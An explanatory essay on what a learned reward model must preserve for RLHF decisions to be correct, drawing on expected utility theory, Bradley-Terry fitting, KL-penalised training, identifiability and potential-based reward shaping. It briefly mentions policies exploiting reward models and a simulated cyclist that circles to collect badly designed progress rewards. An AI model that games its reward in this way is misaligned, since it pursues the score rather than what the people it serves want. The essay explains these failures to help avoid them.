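# What a Learned Reward Model Must Preserve for Decisions to Be Correct

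## What is a reward model, and what decisions does it make?

A reward model is a computer program, usually a neural network, that takes in a piece of behaviour and returns a number, with higher numbers for better behaviour. Companies that build language models fit reward models to human judgments, such as "this answer is better than that one", and then train the language model to give answers that score highly. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), came out of research on simulated robots and video games and became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. It is now one part of a longer process. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) lists three kinds of training that turn a raw language model into an assistant: imitation of example answers, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks with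 checkable answers, such as mathematics. Reward models matter most in preference training, where there is no answer key and the judges may be people or other AI systems.

The scores are a proxy for how much better one answer is than another for the people it should serve, which nobody can observe directly. Some errors in the scores, such as rating every answer ten points too high, don't affect the answers that training produces, while others reverse which answers it favors. Decision theorists studied the same problem for choices under risk long before language models existed, and their vocabulary applies here.

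### Outcomes, lotteries and expected utility

A preference is a judgment that one thing is better than another. Expected utility theory describes how a rational person should act on preferences when the results are uncertain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of someone deciding whether to bring an umbrella on a long walk. The three possible outcomes, in the walker's order of preference, are staying dry with free hands, staying dry but having to carry an umbrella, and getting wet. The chance of rain is 60 per cent.

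Taking the umbrella leads to the middle outcome for certain. Leaving it at home is a lottery, an option that yields each of several outcomes with a known probability. This lottery has a 60 per cent chance of the worst outcome and a 40 per cent chance of the best. Ranking the three outcomes is not enough to choose between the options, because the certain outcome ranks between the two possible outcomes of the lottery. The choice also requires a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. An option's expected utility is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the probability of its outcome under that option. The rational choice is the option with the highest expected utility.

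| | First walker | Second walker |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of dry, hands free | 10 | 8 |
| Utility of dry, carrying umbrella | 5 | 4 |
| Utility of wet | 0 | 2 |
| Expected utility of taking the umbrella | 5 | 4 |
| Expected utility of leaving it | 4 | 4.4 |

Both walkers rank the outcomes in the same order, yet the first should take the umbrella and the second should leave it, because the gaps between their outcomes differ. For the first walker, a soaking is as far below carrying an umbrella as free hands are above it. For the second, free hands are 4 points above carrying an umbrella and a soaking is only 2 below. Adding 100 to all of one walker's numbers, or doubling them, would not change that walker's choice, so only the order of the outcomes and the relative sizes of the gaps matter. Utility in this sense measures preference, including preference between lotteries. Contemporary decision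 theorists do not usually take it to measure pleasure or money.

### Reward, return, policy and regret

Reinforcement learning concerns behaviour over many steps. Lambert's simplest example is a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. At each step it is in a state (the current temperature) and takes an action (heater on or off). A reward function gives each step a number, in this case 1 if the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, for instance "heater on whenever the room is below 70". The thermostat does not control how fast the room warms, which depends on physics.

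The return is the sum of the rewards along a course of behaviour, with later rewards discounted. At a discount factor of 0.9, three steps with a reward of 1 each have a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Both the policy and the environment can be random, so a policy amounts to a lottery over courses of behaviour, with the return as the utility. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return.

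Regret is the true value lost by following the policy that a learned reward recommends instead of the best policy. If the first walker acted on the second walker's numbers and left the umbrella at home, the expected utility under the first walker's own numbers would be 4 instead of the 5 that was available, so the regret would be 1. The learned reward affects regret only through the choice it leads to.

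The standard set-up for language models is much simpler than for thermostats. The state is the prompt (the text the model replies to), and the action is the entire response. The reward model gives the whole response one score and the episode ends, so there are no later rewards to discount. The policy is the language model itself, because it assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Multiple steps and discounting apply again when a model holds a long conversation or works through a task with many actions.

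### From comparisons to a reward model

An engineer can write down the reward for a thermostat, but it is much less clear how to write one for a helpful answer, or even for a good backflip. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used human comparisons instead. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game and took three to five seconds to pick the better clip. A neural network learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. In some of the tasks, people found comparisons easier to give than numerical scores, and the comparisons were equally useful for learning.

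Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the idea to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, and called the result InstructGPT. OpenAI trained ChatGPT by the same methods with slight changes in the data collection. The work had three stages:

1. A team of about 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, on about 13,000 prompts.
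2. For 33,000 prompts the contractors ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst. A ranking of four responses contains 6 pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36. The researchers fitted a reward model with 6 billion parameters to these pairs.
3. On a further 31,000 prompts, the language model produced responses, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to raise the scores.

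The gain was large enough that the contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

The second stage needs an assumption that links choices to scores. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. For two responses y and y′ to the same prompt,

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(λ[r(y) − r(y′)]),

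where r is the reward and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The factor λ is the precision of the judge's choices. At a high λ the judge almost always picks the response with the higher reward, and at a λ near zero the judge might as well toss a coin. InstructGPT's formula has λ = 1. Christiano and colleagues compare the scheme to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings gives the chance that one player beats the other.

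Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters so that the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible. For each comparison, with y the response that the person chose and y′ the one that the person rejected, the loss is

−log σ(λ[r(y) − r(y′)]),

and training lowers the average of this quantity over all comparisons. Suppose response A has a score of 2 and response B a score of 1, with λ = 1. The formula puts the probability that a judge prefers A at σ(1), or 73 per cent. A judge who does pick A adds a loss of 0.31, and one who picks B adds 1.31. Now suppose that 73 out of 100 judges pick A. With a score gap of 1 the average loss is 0.58. A gap of 0.5 would raise it to 0.61 and a gap of 2 to 0.67, so training settles on a gap close to 1. The method thus infers how much better A is from how often people disagree about it. That is a strong assumption about people, and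 Christiano and colleagues already softened it: their version allows a 10 per cent chance that the judge answers at random, because human error does not vanish even when one clip is far better.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding the same amount to the scores of A and B would not change the loss, so the comparisons don't determine the general level of the scores. Developers set that level by convention. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, shifted the scores so that the contractors' example answers averaged zero.

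### From a reward model to a policy

One might expect the third stage to look for the response with the highest score and train the model to give it every time. In practice that goes wrong, because a reward model is a fallible copy of human judgment, and hard optimisation tends to find responses whose scores are high for bad reasons. Developers therefore hold the policy near its starting point. With π for the policy, π₀ for the starting model and x for the prompt, training maximises

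average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A larger β keeps the policy closer to where it began. Papers differ on the symbol: Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, use β for the inverse, so that a larger value there lets the policy move further.

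Take responses A and B again, with scores of 2 and 1, and a starting model that gives each a probability of 50 per cent. At β = 1, the policy that maximises the penalised reward produces A with a probability of 73 per cent. At β = 0.1, that probability is above 99.99 per cent. With a score gap of 2 and β = 1, it would be 88 per cent. The decision is a set of probabilities, and it depends on the size of the score gap as well as on which response scores higher.

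Developers use reward models for other decisions too. In rejection sampling, a simpler technique, the language model writes several answers to each prompt and the developer keeps the highest-scoring ones as training examples. Ouyang and colleagues used reward scores to choose among versions of their imitation-trained model. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) describes all of RLHF as choosing one model from a set of feasible ones.

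### When is a reward model correct enough?

The obvious check on a reward model is to count how often it scores the response people chose above the one they rejected. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on the choices of some contractors. The models correctly predicted 72.4 per cent of those contractors' choices and 69.6 per cent of other contractors' choices. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time, so by this measure the models had little room to improve.

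This kind of accuracy is a poor guide to decisions, however. Suppose the true values of A and B are 2 and 1, and a reward model scores them 2 and 1.9. The order is right, so the model will pass every test that counts correct orderings. But at β = 0.1, the policy trained on it gives the worse answer about 27 per cent of the time, while a policy trained on the true values would almost never give it. A second reward model, with scores of 12 and 11, is further from the true values on both responses but leads to exactly the right policy. Counting correct orderings also gives every comparison the same weight, whether it concerns a spelling mistake or, in Whitfill and Slocum's example, dangerous medical advice.

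A better standard is to call a reward model correct enough when it leads to the same decisions as the true utility function would. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) measures a reward model's correctness by how well the resulting policy performs, because training a policy is the model's main use. Halpern and colleagues likewise hold that the reward model matters only through the policy it produces. This standard is more lenient than requiring the true numbers, since the scores of 12 and 11 satisfy it. It is also harder to check, because nobody has the true utility function to compare with.

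### What the data leave open and what a decision tolerates

One way forward is to ask what a given kind of data could establish at best. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, set the problem out in a form that applies to any kind of feedback and any use of the reward. Let R* be the true reward function. Write f(R) for the data that a reward function R would give rise to if one could collect them without limit, and g(R) for the decision that it leads to, such as the best policy. A sound learning method ends with some reward function R′ that fits the data, which means that f(R′) = f(R*). The data cannot tell it which one. The decision is safe if

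f(R′) = f(R*) implies g(R′) = g(R*).

Which reward functions fit the data equally well, which of them lead to the same decision as the true reward function, and do all of them lead to it?

Partial identifiability means that several reward functions fit the data, even when the data are unlimited. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) observes that RLHF can still produce useful policies in this situation. Partial identifiability is a problem only when the reward functions that fit the data lead to different choices for the decision at hand.

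Suppose a learner may ask the first walker only which of two certain outcomes is better, and the walker always answers correctly. The answers reveal only the order of the three outcomes. The true numbers 10, 5 and 0 fit that order, but so do 8, 4 and 2, and no further question of this kind can distinguish them. Either set leads to the right choice between certain outcomes. But if the learner has to decide about the umbrella with a 60 per cent chance of rain, 8, 4 and 2 give the wrong decision. Whether a kind of feedback is good enough therefore depends on the decision it has to support.

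Skalse and colleagues study invariances, which are changes to the reward that leave a given object unchanged. For example, adding the same constant to the scores of both responses to a prompt does not change Bradley-Terry comparisons between them. It also does not change the policy that training produces for that prompt, so the constant does not need to be learned from the comparisons. In general, the data are sufficient when every change to the reward that they cannot detect still leads to a correct decision.

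Under this condition, a decision that loses a little is as wrong as one that loses a lot, so regret is needed to tell them apart. The condition also assumes unlimited data and judges who exactly fit the learning method's model of how they choose. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real data sets are finite and that real people seldom fit the model. A kind of feedback that meets the condition may therefore still produce a bad reward model in practice. If a kind of feedback does not meet the condition, collecting more of it will not help.

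## Which features of a utility function settle a choice?

In 1944, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* exactly which changes to a utility function leave every choice between lotteries the same. Their theorem also gave the numbers a meaning, which many economists had doubted they had. According to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Vilfredo Pareto and other "ordinalists" accepted only people's choices as evidence of utility. If someone picks tea over coffee and coffee over milk, their utilities for the three drinks could be 3, 2 and 1, or equally well 100, 0 and −8. If both sets of numbers are correct, it makes little sense to tell anyone to maximise expected utility, because the best option can depend on which set they use. Choices between lotteries solve this problem because they reveal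 more about utility than choices between certain outcomes. The philosopher Frank Ramsey found this solution in 1926, and von Neumann later rediscovered it.

### The same order, the opposite choice

Suppose a programmer wants help with a slow program. A patch would certainly make it somewhat faster. A complete rewrite would make it very fast if it succeeded, but would break it if it failed. The programmer's utilities are 10 for a very fast program, 6 for a patched one and 0 for a broken one. If the rewrite has an even chance of success, its expected utility is 5, so the patch is the better choice.

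Squaring the utilities gives 100, 36 and 0. As with the two walkers, their order stays the same but the choice reverses, because the rewrite now has an expected utility of 50 and the patch has 36.

Squaring the utilities changes the choice because it lowers the indifference probability, the chance of success at which the rewrite is exactly as good as the patch. With the original numbers, 10p = 6 gives p = 0.6. With the squared numbers, 100p = 36 gives p = 0.36. An even chance of success falls between these two values, so the patch is better under the original utilities and the rewrite is better under the squared ones.

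### The axioms and the theorem

Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, states the theorem in modern form and proves it in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The set of outcomes is finite. Mixing two lotteries p and q with weight α means playing p with probability α and q otherwise. The theorem assumes that a person's preferences between lotteries meet four conditions:

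- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if p is at least as good as q, and q at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r.
- Continuity: if q ranks between p and r, and p is strictly better than r, then some mixture of p and r is better than q and some other mixture of them is worse.
- Independence: if p is better than q, then mixing each of them with the same third lottery, with the same weight, leaves the first mixture better than the second. If p and q are equally good, so are the mixtures.

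*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds a fifth condition, that only the final probabilities of the outcomes matter, however many stages the lottery has. Li builds this condition in by defining a lottery only by those probabilities.

If preferences meet these conditions, there is a utility function u such that one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. The proof constructs u by giving the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. The utility of any other outcome x is the probability α at which the person is indifferent between getting x for certain and a lottery that yields the best outcome with probability α and the worst otherwise. The patch has a utility of 0.6.

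Independence then extends the numbers from outcomes to lotteries. Suppose an option has a 50 per cent chance of producing a patched program, a 20 per cent chance of a very fast one and a 30 per cent chance of a broken one. The programmer can replace "patched" with its equivalent, a 60 per cent chance of "very fast" and a 40 per cent chance of "broken", without making the option better or worse. The total chance of a very fast program is then 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5, so the option is as good as the rewrite when the rewrite is equally likely to produce a very fast program or a broken one. The same substitution turns any lottery into one between the best and worst outcomes, and the programmer prefers the lottery with the higher chance of the best outcome.

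A programmer might prefer a very fast program to a patched one, but choose the patched one if the fast one carried any chance of deleting data, however tiny. This preference violates continuity, so no utility function of this kind can represent it.

### Why only ratios of differences survive

Suppose two functions u and v both represent the same person's preferences by expected utility. The following steps show how closely they must agree.

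1. If the person is indifferent between all outcomes, both functions are constant and differ only by an added constant. Otherwise, let b be a best outcome and w a worst one, so that u(b) > u(w) and v(b) > v(w).
2. Take any outcome x. As the chance of b in a lottery between b and w rises from 0 to 1, the lottery's expected utility rises steadily from u(w) to u(b). At exactly one probability α it equals u(x), and there the person is indifferent between x and the lottery.
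3. At that point u(x) = α·u(b) + (1 − α)·u(w), which gives α = [u(x) − u(w)] / [u(b) − u(w)].
4. The probability α is a fact about the person's preferences, so it is the same for v. Hence v(x) = v(w) + α·[v(b) − v(w)].
5. Putting the expression for α into this equation gives v(x) = k·u(x) + m, where k = [v(b) − v(w)] / [u(b) − u(w)] and m = v(w) − k·u(w). Both differences in k are positive, so k is positive.

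The function v is therefore a positive affine transformation of u. Conversely, replacing u by k·u + m, with k positive, turns every expected utility E into k·E + m, which preserves the order of the lotteries. Squaring is not a positive affine transformation. One that takes 0 to 0 and 10 to 100 must have k = 10 and m = 0, so it would take 6 to 60, whereas squaring takes 6 to 36.

In a ratio of utility differences such as [u(x) − u(y)] / [u(z) − u(t)], the constant m cancels within each difference and the factor k cancels in the division. The ratio of the worst-to-middle gap to the worst-to-best gap is an indifference probability, by step 3. Other ratios follow from these. For example, the gap between "broken" and "patched" is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times the gap between "patched" and "very fast". Once the best and worst of n outcomes are known, the remaining n − 2 indifference probabilities determine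 every choice between lotteries over them.

Choices do not depend on ratios of the utilities themselves. Adding 10 to the programmer's numbers gives 20, 16 and 10, which raises the patch from 60 to 80 per cent of the top score without changing any preference. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares utility to temperature. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and units, so 20°C is twice 10°C only on the Celsius scale, but the relative sizes of temperature differences are the same on both. Such a scale is called an interval scale, which is a type of cardinal scale. An ordinal scale shows only which of two values is higher. Most changes to utilities that preserve their order alter some choice between lotteries, so the uniqueness theorem contradicts an ordinal view of utility, although Li remarks that it fits one.

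One of Li's illustrations accidentally contains such a change. It gives utilities of 1 for a holiday in Paris, 0.7 for Rome and 0 for a remote village, and presents 5, 3.5 and 1 as equivalent. But multiplying by 4 and adding 1, which takes 1 to 5 and 0 to 1, takes 0.7 to 3.8. With 3.5, the indifference probability is 2.5/4 = 0.625 instead of 0.7. A traveller using the second set would therefore choose a 65 per cent chance of Paris, with the village otherwise, over a certain trip to Rome, although Rome is better under the original utilities.

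### When order is enough

Order settles any choice between certain outcomes, and it is also enough for some lotteries. Arrange the outcomes from worst to best and call the gap between neighbouring utilities a step. Then

expected utility of p − expected utility of q = sum over all steps of (size of the step) × (chance that p clears it − chance that q clears it).

If p is at least as likely as the alternative to clear each step, no term in the sum is negative, whatever the sizes of the steps. Economists call this first-order stochastic dominance. A rewrite with a 70 per cent chance of success dominates one with a 50 per cent chance, so choosing between them doesn't require knowing how much better a very fast program is than a broken one.

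If each option is more likely than the other to clear some step, the relative sizes of the steps decide the choice. The patch is certain to clear the step from "broken" to "patched", which adds 6 to the utility, and the rewrite has an even chance of clearing it. Only the rewrite can clear the next step, to "very fast", which adds 4, and it has the same even chance of doing so. The patch's advantage is 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 1. With the squared utilities, the steps are 36 and 64 and the advantage is −14, so the rewrite is the better choice.

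### When a wrong ratio does no harm

Suppose a learner learns the squares of the true utilities, which gives an indifference probability of 0.36 instead of the true 0.6. Whether this error matters depends on which choices come up. Regret in this table is measured in the programmer's true utilities.

| Chance that the rewrite succeeds | Best choice | Learner's choice | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | patch | patch | 0 |
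| 40% | patch | rewrite | 2 |
| 50% | patch | rewrite | 1 |
| 55% | patch | rewrite | 0.5 |
| 70% | rewrite | rewrite | 0 |

The learner chooses wrongly only when the chance of success is between 36 and 60 per cent. Mistakes near the true threshold matter little because the two options are almost equally good there. If every available rewrite had a chance of success below 30 or above 70 per cent, the wrong ratio would cause no mistakes.

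Errors about rare and very bad outcomes are more dangerous, because a small probability multiplied by a large gap in utility can decide a choice. Suppose the programmer is indifferent between a broken program and a lottery with a 90 per cent chance of a very fast one and a 10 per cent chance of deleted data. Then 0 = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × u, so deleted data has a utility of −90. A learner who knows only that it ranks last might put it at −10. Now consider a rewrite with a 69 per cent chance of success, a 29 per cent chance of breaking the program and a 2 per cent chance of deleting the data. Its true expected utility is 5.1, which is lower than the patch's, but the learner calculates 6.7 and wrongly recommends the rewrite.

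Gaps must also be weighed against each other across prompts when one policy has to handle them all, and between early and late rewards when behaviour takes many steps. Changes in the gaps that don't cross such a threshold leave a choice between separate options the same, but they still alter an RLHF policy, because its probabilities shift with every change in a score gap.

### Strength of preference and attitude to risk

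The theorem does not justify reading the ratio 0.6 as a measure of satisfaction, as if the patch took the programmer 60 per cent of the way from a broken program to a very fast one. Daniel Ellsberg pointed out in 1954 that earlier economists such as Jevons and Marshall had used "utility" for a quantity that explains choices without risk. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility is a different concept, derived from choices between lotteries.

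In *Relative Risk Aversion*, Dyer and Sarin (1981) illustrate the difference with oranges. Someone is indifferent between three oranges for certain and an even chance of eight or none. The lottery yields four oranges on average, so by the standard definition this person is averse to risk. But this person may value the first three oranges exactly as much as the next five. Dyer and Sarin call such a person relatively risk neutral, because the declining value of extra oranges fully explains the indifference.

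They represent strength of preference by a second function v, where v(w) − v(x) is greater than v(y) − v(z) exactly when the person prefers w to x more strongly than y to z. Like u, v is unique up to positive affine transformations, and it ranks the outcomes in the same order, but its ratios can differ from those of u. Both sets of numbers in the programmer's example could therefore be true of one person, with 0, 6 and 10 as strengths of preference and their squares as utilities. This programmer would place the patch 60 per cent of the way from the worst outcome to the best, but would still gamble on the rewrite at even odds because they like risk.

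The economist John Harsanyi thought that a rational person's preferences between lotteries should depend only on how strongly the person feels about the outcomes. Ellsberg and the decision theorist Peter Fishburn disagreed, because the axioms for strength of preference do not involve risk. David Bell and Howard Raiffa took a position in between. They argued that utility u should equal v, e^(kv) or −e^(−kv), up to a positive affine transformation, where v is strength of preference and k > 0 is a constant. If they are right, one well-chosen lottery question would be enough to convert all of a person's strengths of preference into utilities.

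*Strength of Preference and Risky Choice* sets out the exact condition, which Sarin found, under which the two functions agree. If two options differ only when a coin lands heads, how much better one seems than the other must not depend on what both yield on tails. The condition is plausible, but as Dyer and Sarin point out, it does not follow from von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

The theorem's account of choice still holds, and Dyer and Sarin agree that ranking lotteries requires only u. The distinction between u and v matters when choosing evidence, because a question like "how much better is this answer?" asks about v. Dyer and Sarin note that people can report strengths of preference by introspection, but no observed choice can verify those reports. Asking how much someone would pay for each improvement introduces money as a second good, and it works only if the value of money does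 not depend on which outcome the person already has.

Dyer and Sarin suggest measuring u and v together where lottery questions are easy to answer, then applying the relation between them where such questions are hard. A car buyer, for example, may be able to answer lottery questions about cost but not about appearance. This approach assumes that a person's relative attitude to risk is the same for both attributes, which Dyer and Sarin offer as a conjecture to test.

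### When the probabilities are unknown

So far, the programmer has known the chances. If the chances are unknown, an observer has to infer both beliefs and utilities from choices, and the choices may not be enough to separate the two. Suppose the rewrite succeeds if an old software library still works and fails otherwise. The programmer thinks the two cases are equally likely, and the utilities are 10, 6 and 0 in both.

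A second description fits the same choices. It lowers the chance that the library works to 25 per cent, doubles all utilities if it works and multiplies them by two-thirds if it doesn't. The expected utility of the patch is then 0.25 × 12 + 0.75 × 4 = 6, and that of the rewrite is 0.25 × 20 = 5, as before. Every other option also keeps its expected utility, which depends only on the product of probability and utility in each state. Decision theorists call utility state-dependent when the value of an outcome depends on the state of the world in which it occurs, as in the second description.

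Either description predicts this programmer's choices. But a learner who combines the second set of utilities with better information about the library can recommend the wrong option. If the true chance is 50 per cent, the learner calculates an expected utility of 8 for the patch and 10 for the rewrite, so it recommends the rewrite. The true expected utilities are 6 for the patch and 5 for the rewrite. Both descriptions give an indifference ratio of 0.6 within each state, but the programmer's choices don't determine how a utility gap in one state compares with a gap in the other.

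In his 1954 theory, Leonard Savage derived probabilities and utilities together from choices. He avoided the problem by assuming that an outcome has the same utility in every state. Choices cannot confirm that assumption, because the second description fits them just as well. It is more direct to tell people the probabilities, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's set-up, or to ask about their beliefs separately. If the programmer accepts that the chance is 50 per cent, the second description is ruled out.

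Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the main theorems, leaves more open. In it people have preferences between propositions, such as "the program is patched". The utility of a proposition is the average utility of the ways in which it could be true, weighted by how probable each would be if the proposition were true. Utility is then unique only up to a fractional linear transformation,

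u′ = (a·u + b) / (c·u + d), with ad − bc > 0,

as long as the probability of each outcome is multiplied by c·u + d, which must be positive everywhere and equal 1 on average.

Suppose the programmer gives "broken", "patched" and "very fast" probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, with utilities of 0, 6 and 10. The transformation u′ = 20u/(u + 10) changes the utilities to 0, 7.5 and 10, and changing the probabilities to 0.125, 0.5 and 0.375 keeps the ranking of all propositions about these outcomes the same. For example, "the program is either broken or very fast" is exactly as good as "the program is patched" under both sets of numbers. But the chance of "very fast", given that the program is either broken or very fast, is 0.6 in the first set and 0.75 in the second. In each set, this chance equals the utility difference between "patched" and "broken" divided by the difference between "very fast"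 and "broken". The ratio is therefore still an indifference probability, but preferences no longer determine its value.

Fixing the probabilities again leaves only positive affine transformations, because c·u + d must then equal 1 for every outcome, which makes c zero. The same follows if utility has neither an upper nor a lower limit, because any nonzero c would make c·u + d negative for some outcomes.

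### Choices that violate independence

Many people make choices that no utility function can explain in the way the theorem requires, a pattern the economist Maurice Allais drew attention to in 1953. For example, the programmer might prefer the certain patch to a rewrite with an even chance of success. If the program then turns out to be 90 per cent likely to be beyond repair whatever anyone does, the options become a 10 per cent chance of a patched program or a 5 per cent chance of a very fast one, and the programmer might now prefer the 5 per cent chance. Under expected utility, the first preference requires an indifference probability above 0.5 and the second requires one below 0.5.

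Lin (2026), in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*, studies theories that drop independence to allow for such choices. One is weighted expected utility, in which each outcome x has a weight w(x) as well as a utility, and the value of a lottery is

sum of u(x)·w(x)·p(x), divided by sum of w(x)·p(x).

With utilities of 0, 6 and 10, a weight of 0.6 for "patched" and weights of 1 for the other two outcomes, the certain patch has a value of 6 and the even gamble has a value of 5. The 10 per cent chance of a patch has a value of 0.375, and the 5 per cent chance of a very fast program has a value of 0.5. These values reproduce both preferences.

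Another theory, disappointment aversion, adds one number for how much people mind results that fall short of a lottery's overall value. If that number is 1, the utilities 0, 6 and 10 give an indifference probability of 0.75. The ratio of utility differences is still 0.6, and preferences still determine it, but a learner needs both the ratio and the extra number to find the indifference probability.

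More data on choices will not always reveal how preferences vary within a population. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proved in 2006 that the frequencies of choices do reveal this if everyone maximises expected utility. Lin proves the same for disappointment aversion, and shows that for weighted expected utility the result holds with three possible prizes but fails with four or more.

A defender of independence can reply that the programmer's choices are inconsistent over time. Before finding out whether the program can be repaired, the programmer plans to attempt the rewrite. If it can be repaired, the programmer faces the original choice and takes the patch, abandoning the plan. Someone who accepts the Allais pattern may answer that a risk already survived can reasonably affect what a person wants next. A designer who learns a reward from people's answers, and who regards independence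 as a requirement of good decisions, can treat violations as errors and fit one utility function despite them. If the designer instead regards the violations as reasonable, the reward needs a richer model than a single number for each outcome.

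## Which reward changes leave the best policy unchanged?

In each choice so far, the programmer picked one option and got its outcome. When there are many steps, the return serves as the utility, and different step rewards can add up to the same returns. A reward function can therefore change in more ways than a utility function can without affecting the best policy.

A change that keeps the step rewards in the same order can still change the best policy, even in a task with no randomness. Suppose a coding agent can earn either 3 on each of two steps, or 5 on the first step and 0 on the second. At a discount factor of 0.9, the returns are 3 + 0.9 × 3 = 5.7 and 5, so the first option is better. Squaring the rewards keeps their order but changes the returns to 17.1 and 25, which makes the second option better.

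### Potential shaping

When the true reward comes only at the end of a long task, engineers often add smaller rewards for progress. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give an example of how this can go wrong. A simulated cyclist loses 1 for every move and gets 100 for reaching a goal, without discounting. An engineer adds 3 for every move in the right direction. A move forward now gives 2 and a move back gives −1, so the pair gains 1, and the cyclist does best by going back and forth forever. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into the same problem in 1998 when they rewarded a simulated cyclist for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. It rode in circles around the starting point.

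The remedy is to take the 3 back whenever the cyclist moves away from the goal. A move forward and a move back then cost 2 together, as they did originally. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, the paper on which the slides are based, turned this idea into a general rule. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential. Potential shaping replaces the reward R by

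R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where a is the action, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. Along a course of behaviour through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the added terms are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and the same happens at every later state. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. The term γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero if the task never ends, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, so the return changes by −Φ(s₀). The agent does not choose its starting state, so every policy's expected return changes by the same amount. The best policy, the ranking of all policies and each policy's regret therefore stay the same.

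For example, suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and a coding agent starts in a state with a potential of 2. It can finish the task, where the potential is 0, by two routes. If it first locates the bug, a state with a potential of 5, the shaping terms are 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 and then −5, for a discounted sum of 2.5 − 0.9 × 5 = −2. If it first tries a guess, a state with a potential of 1, the terms are −1.1 and −1, and the discounted sum is also −2. Locating the bug earns more shaping reward on the first step, but the larger penalty on the second step cancels that advantage.

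The cancellation also occurs within each decision. The value of an action is the expected return from taking it and then following a given policy. Shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by Φ(s), so the gaps between actions stay the same. Large step-by-step disagreements between a learned reward and the true reward may therefore be harmless. Klassen notes that if each state's potential equals the best return available from it, the best return under the shaped reward is zero everywhere. The agent can then choose well by looking only one step ahead. Ng and colleagues report that good potentials substantially shorten learning.

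Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without more knowledge of the environment, any change to the reward other than shaping and multiplication by a positive constant can lead to a worse policy. An engineer often has such knowledge, for instance that a robot cannot pass through a wall. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) shows that knowing which transitions are impossible usually does not help in Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard model of states, actions and rewards. Shaping is still the only addition that is safe in every environment consistent with this knowledge, provided that wherever two successor states are possible, different actions could lead to them. This condition excludes, for example, an environment with only one action but several possible successors, where any added reward is harmless because the agent has no choice.

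### Tasks that end

In a task that never ends, adding 2 to the reward of every step leaves the best policy unchanged. With a discount factor of 0.9, it raises every return by 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + … = 20. Skalse and colleagues point out that adding a constant is a case of potential shaping. In this example, a potential of −20 in every state adds 0.9 × (−20) − (−20) = 2 to the reward of each step.

If the agent can end the task, the same bonus can reverse the best policy. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 until the task ends.

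| Behaviour | Return at −1 per step | Return after adding 2 to each step |
|---|---|---|
| Finish after 3 steps | −2.71 | 2.71 |
| Finish after 10 steps | −6.51 | 6.51 |
| Never finish | −10 | 10 |

With the original reward, the agent should finish as quickly as possible. With the bonus, it should never finish.

Potential shaping avoids this problem because a terminal state, in which the task is over, must have a potential of zero. If the potential is −20 everywhere else, the last step receives an addition of 0.9 × 0 + 20 = 20 instead of 2. This equals the discounted value of receiving 2 on that step and every later one, so an agent loses nothing by finishing. A plain bonus of 2 per step has no such final addition, so an agent that finishes forfeits the later bonuses. The plain bonus would be harmless if every course of behaviour lasted equally long, since each would receive the same total.

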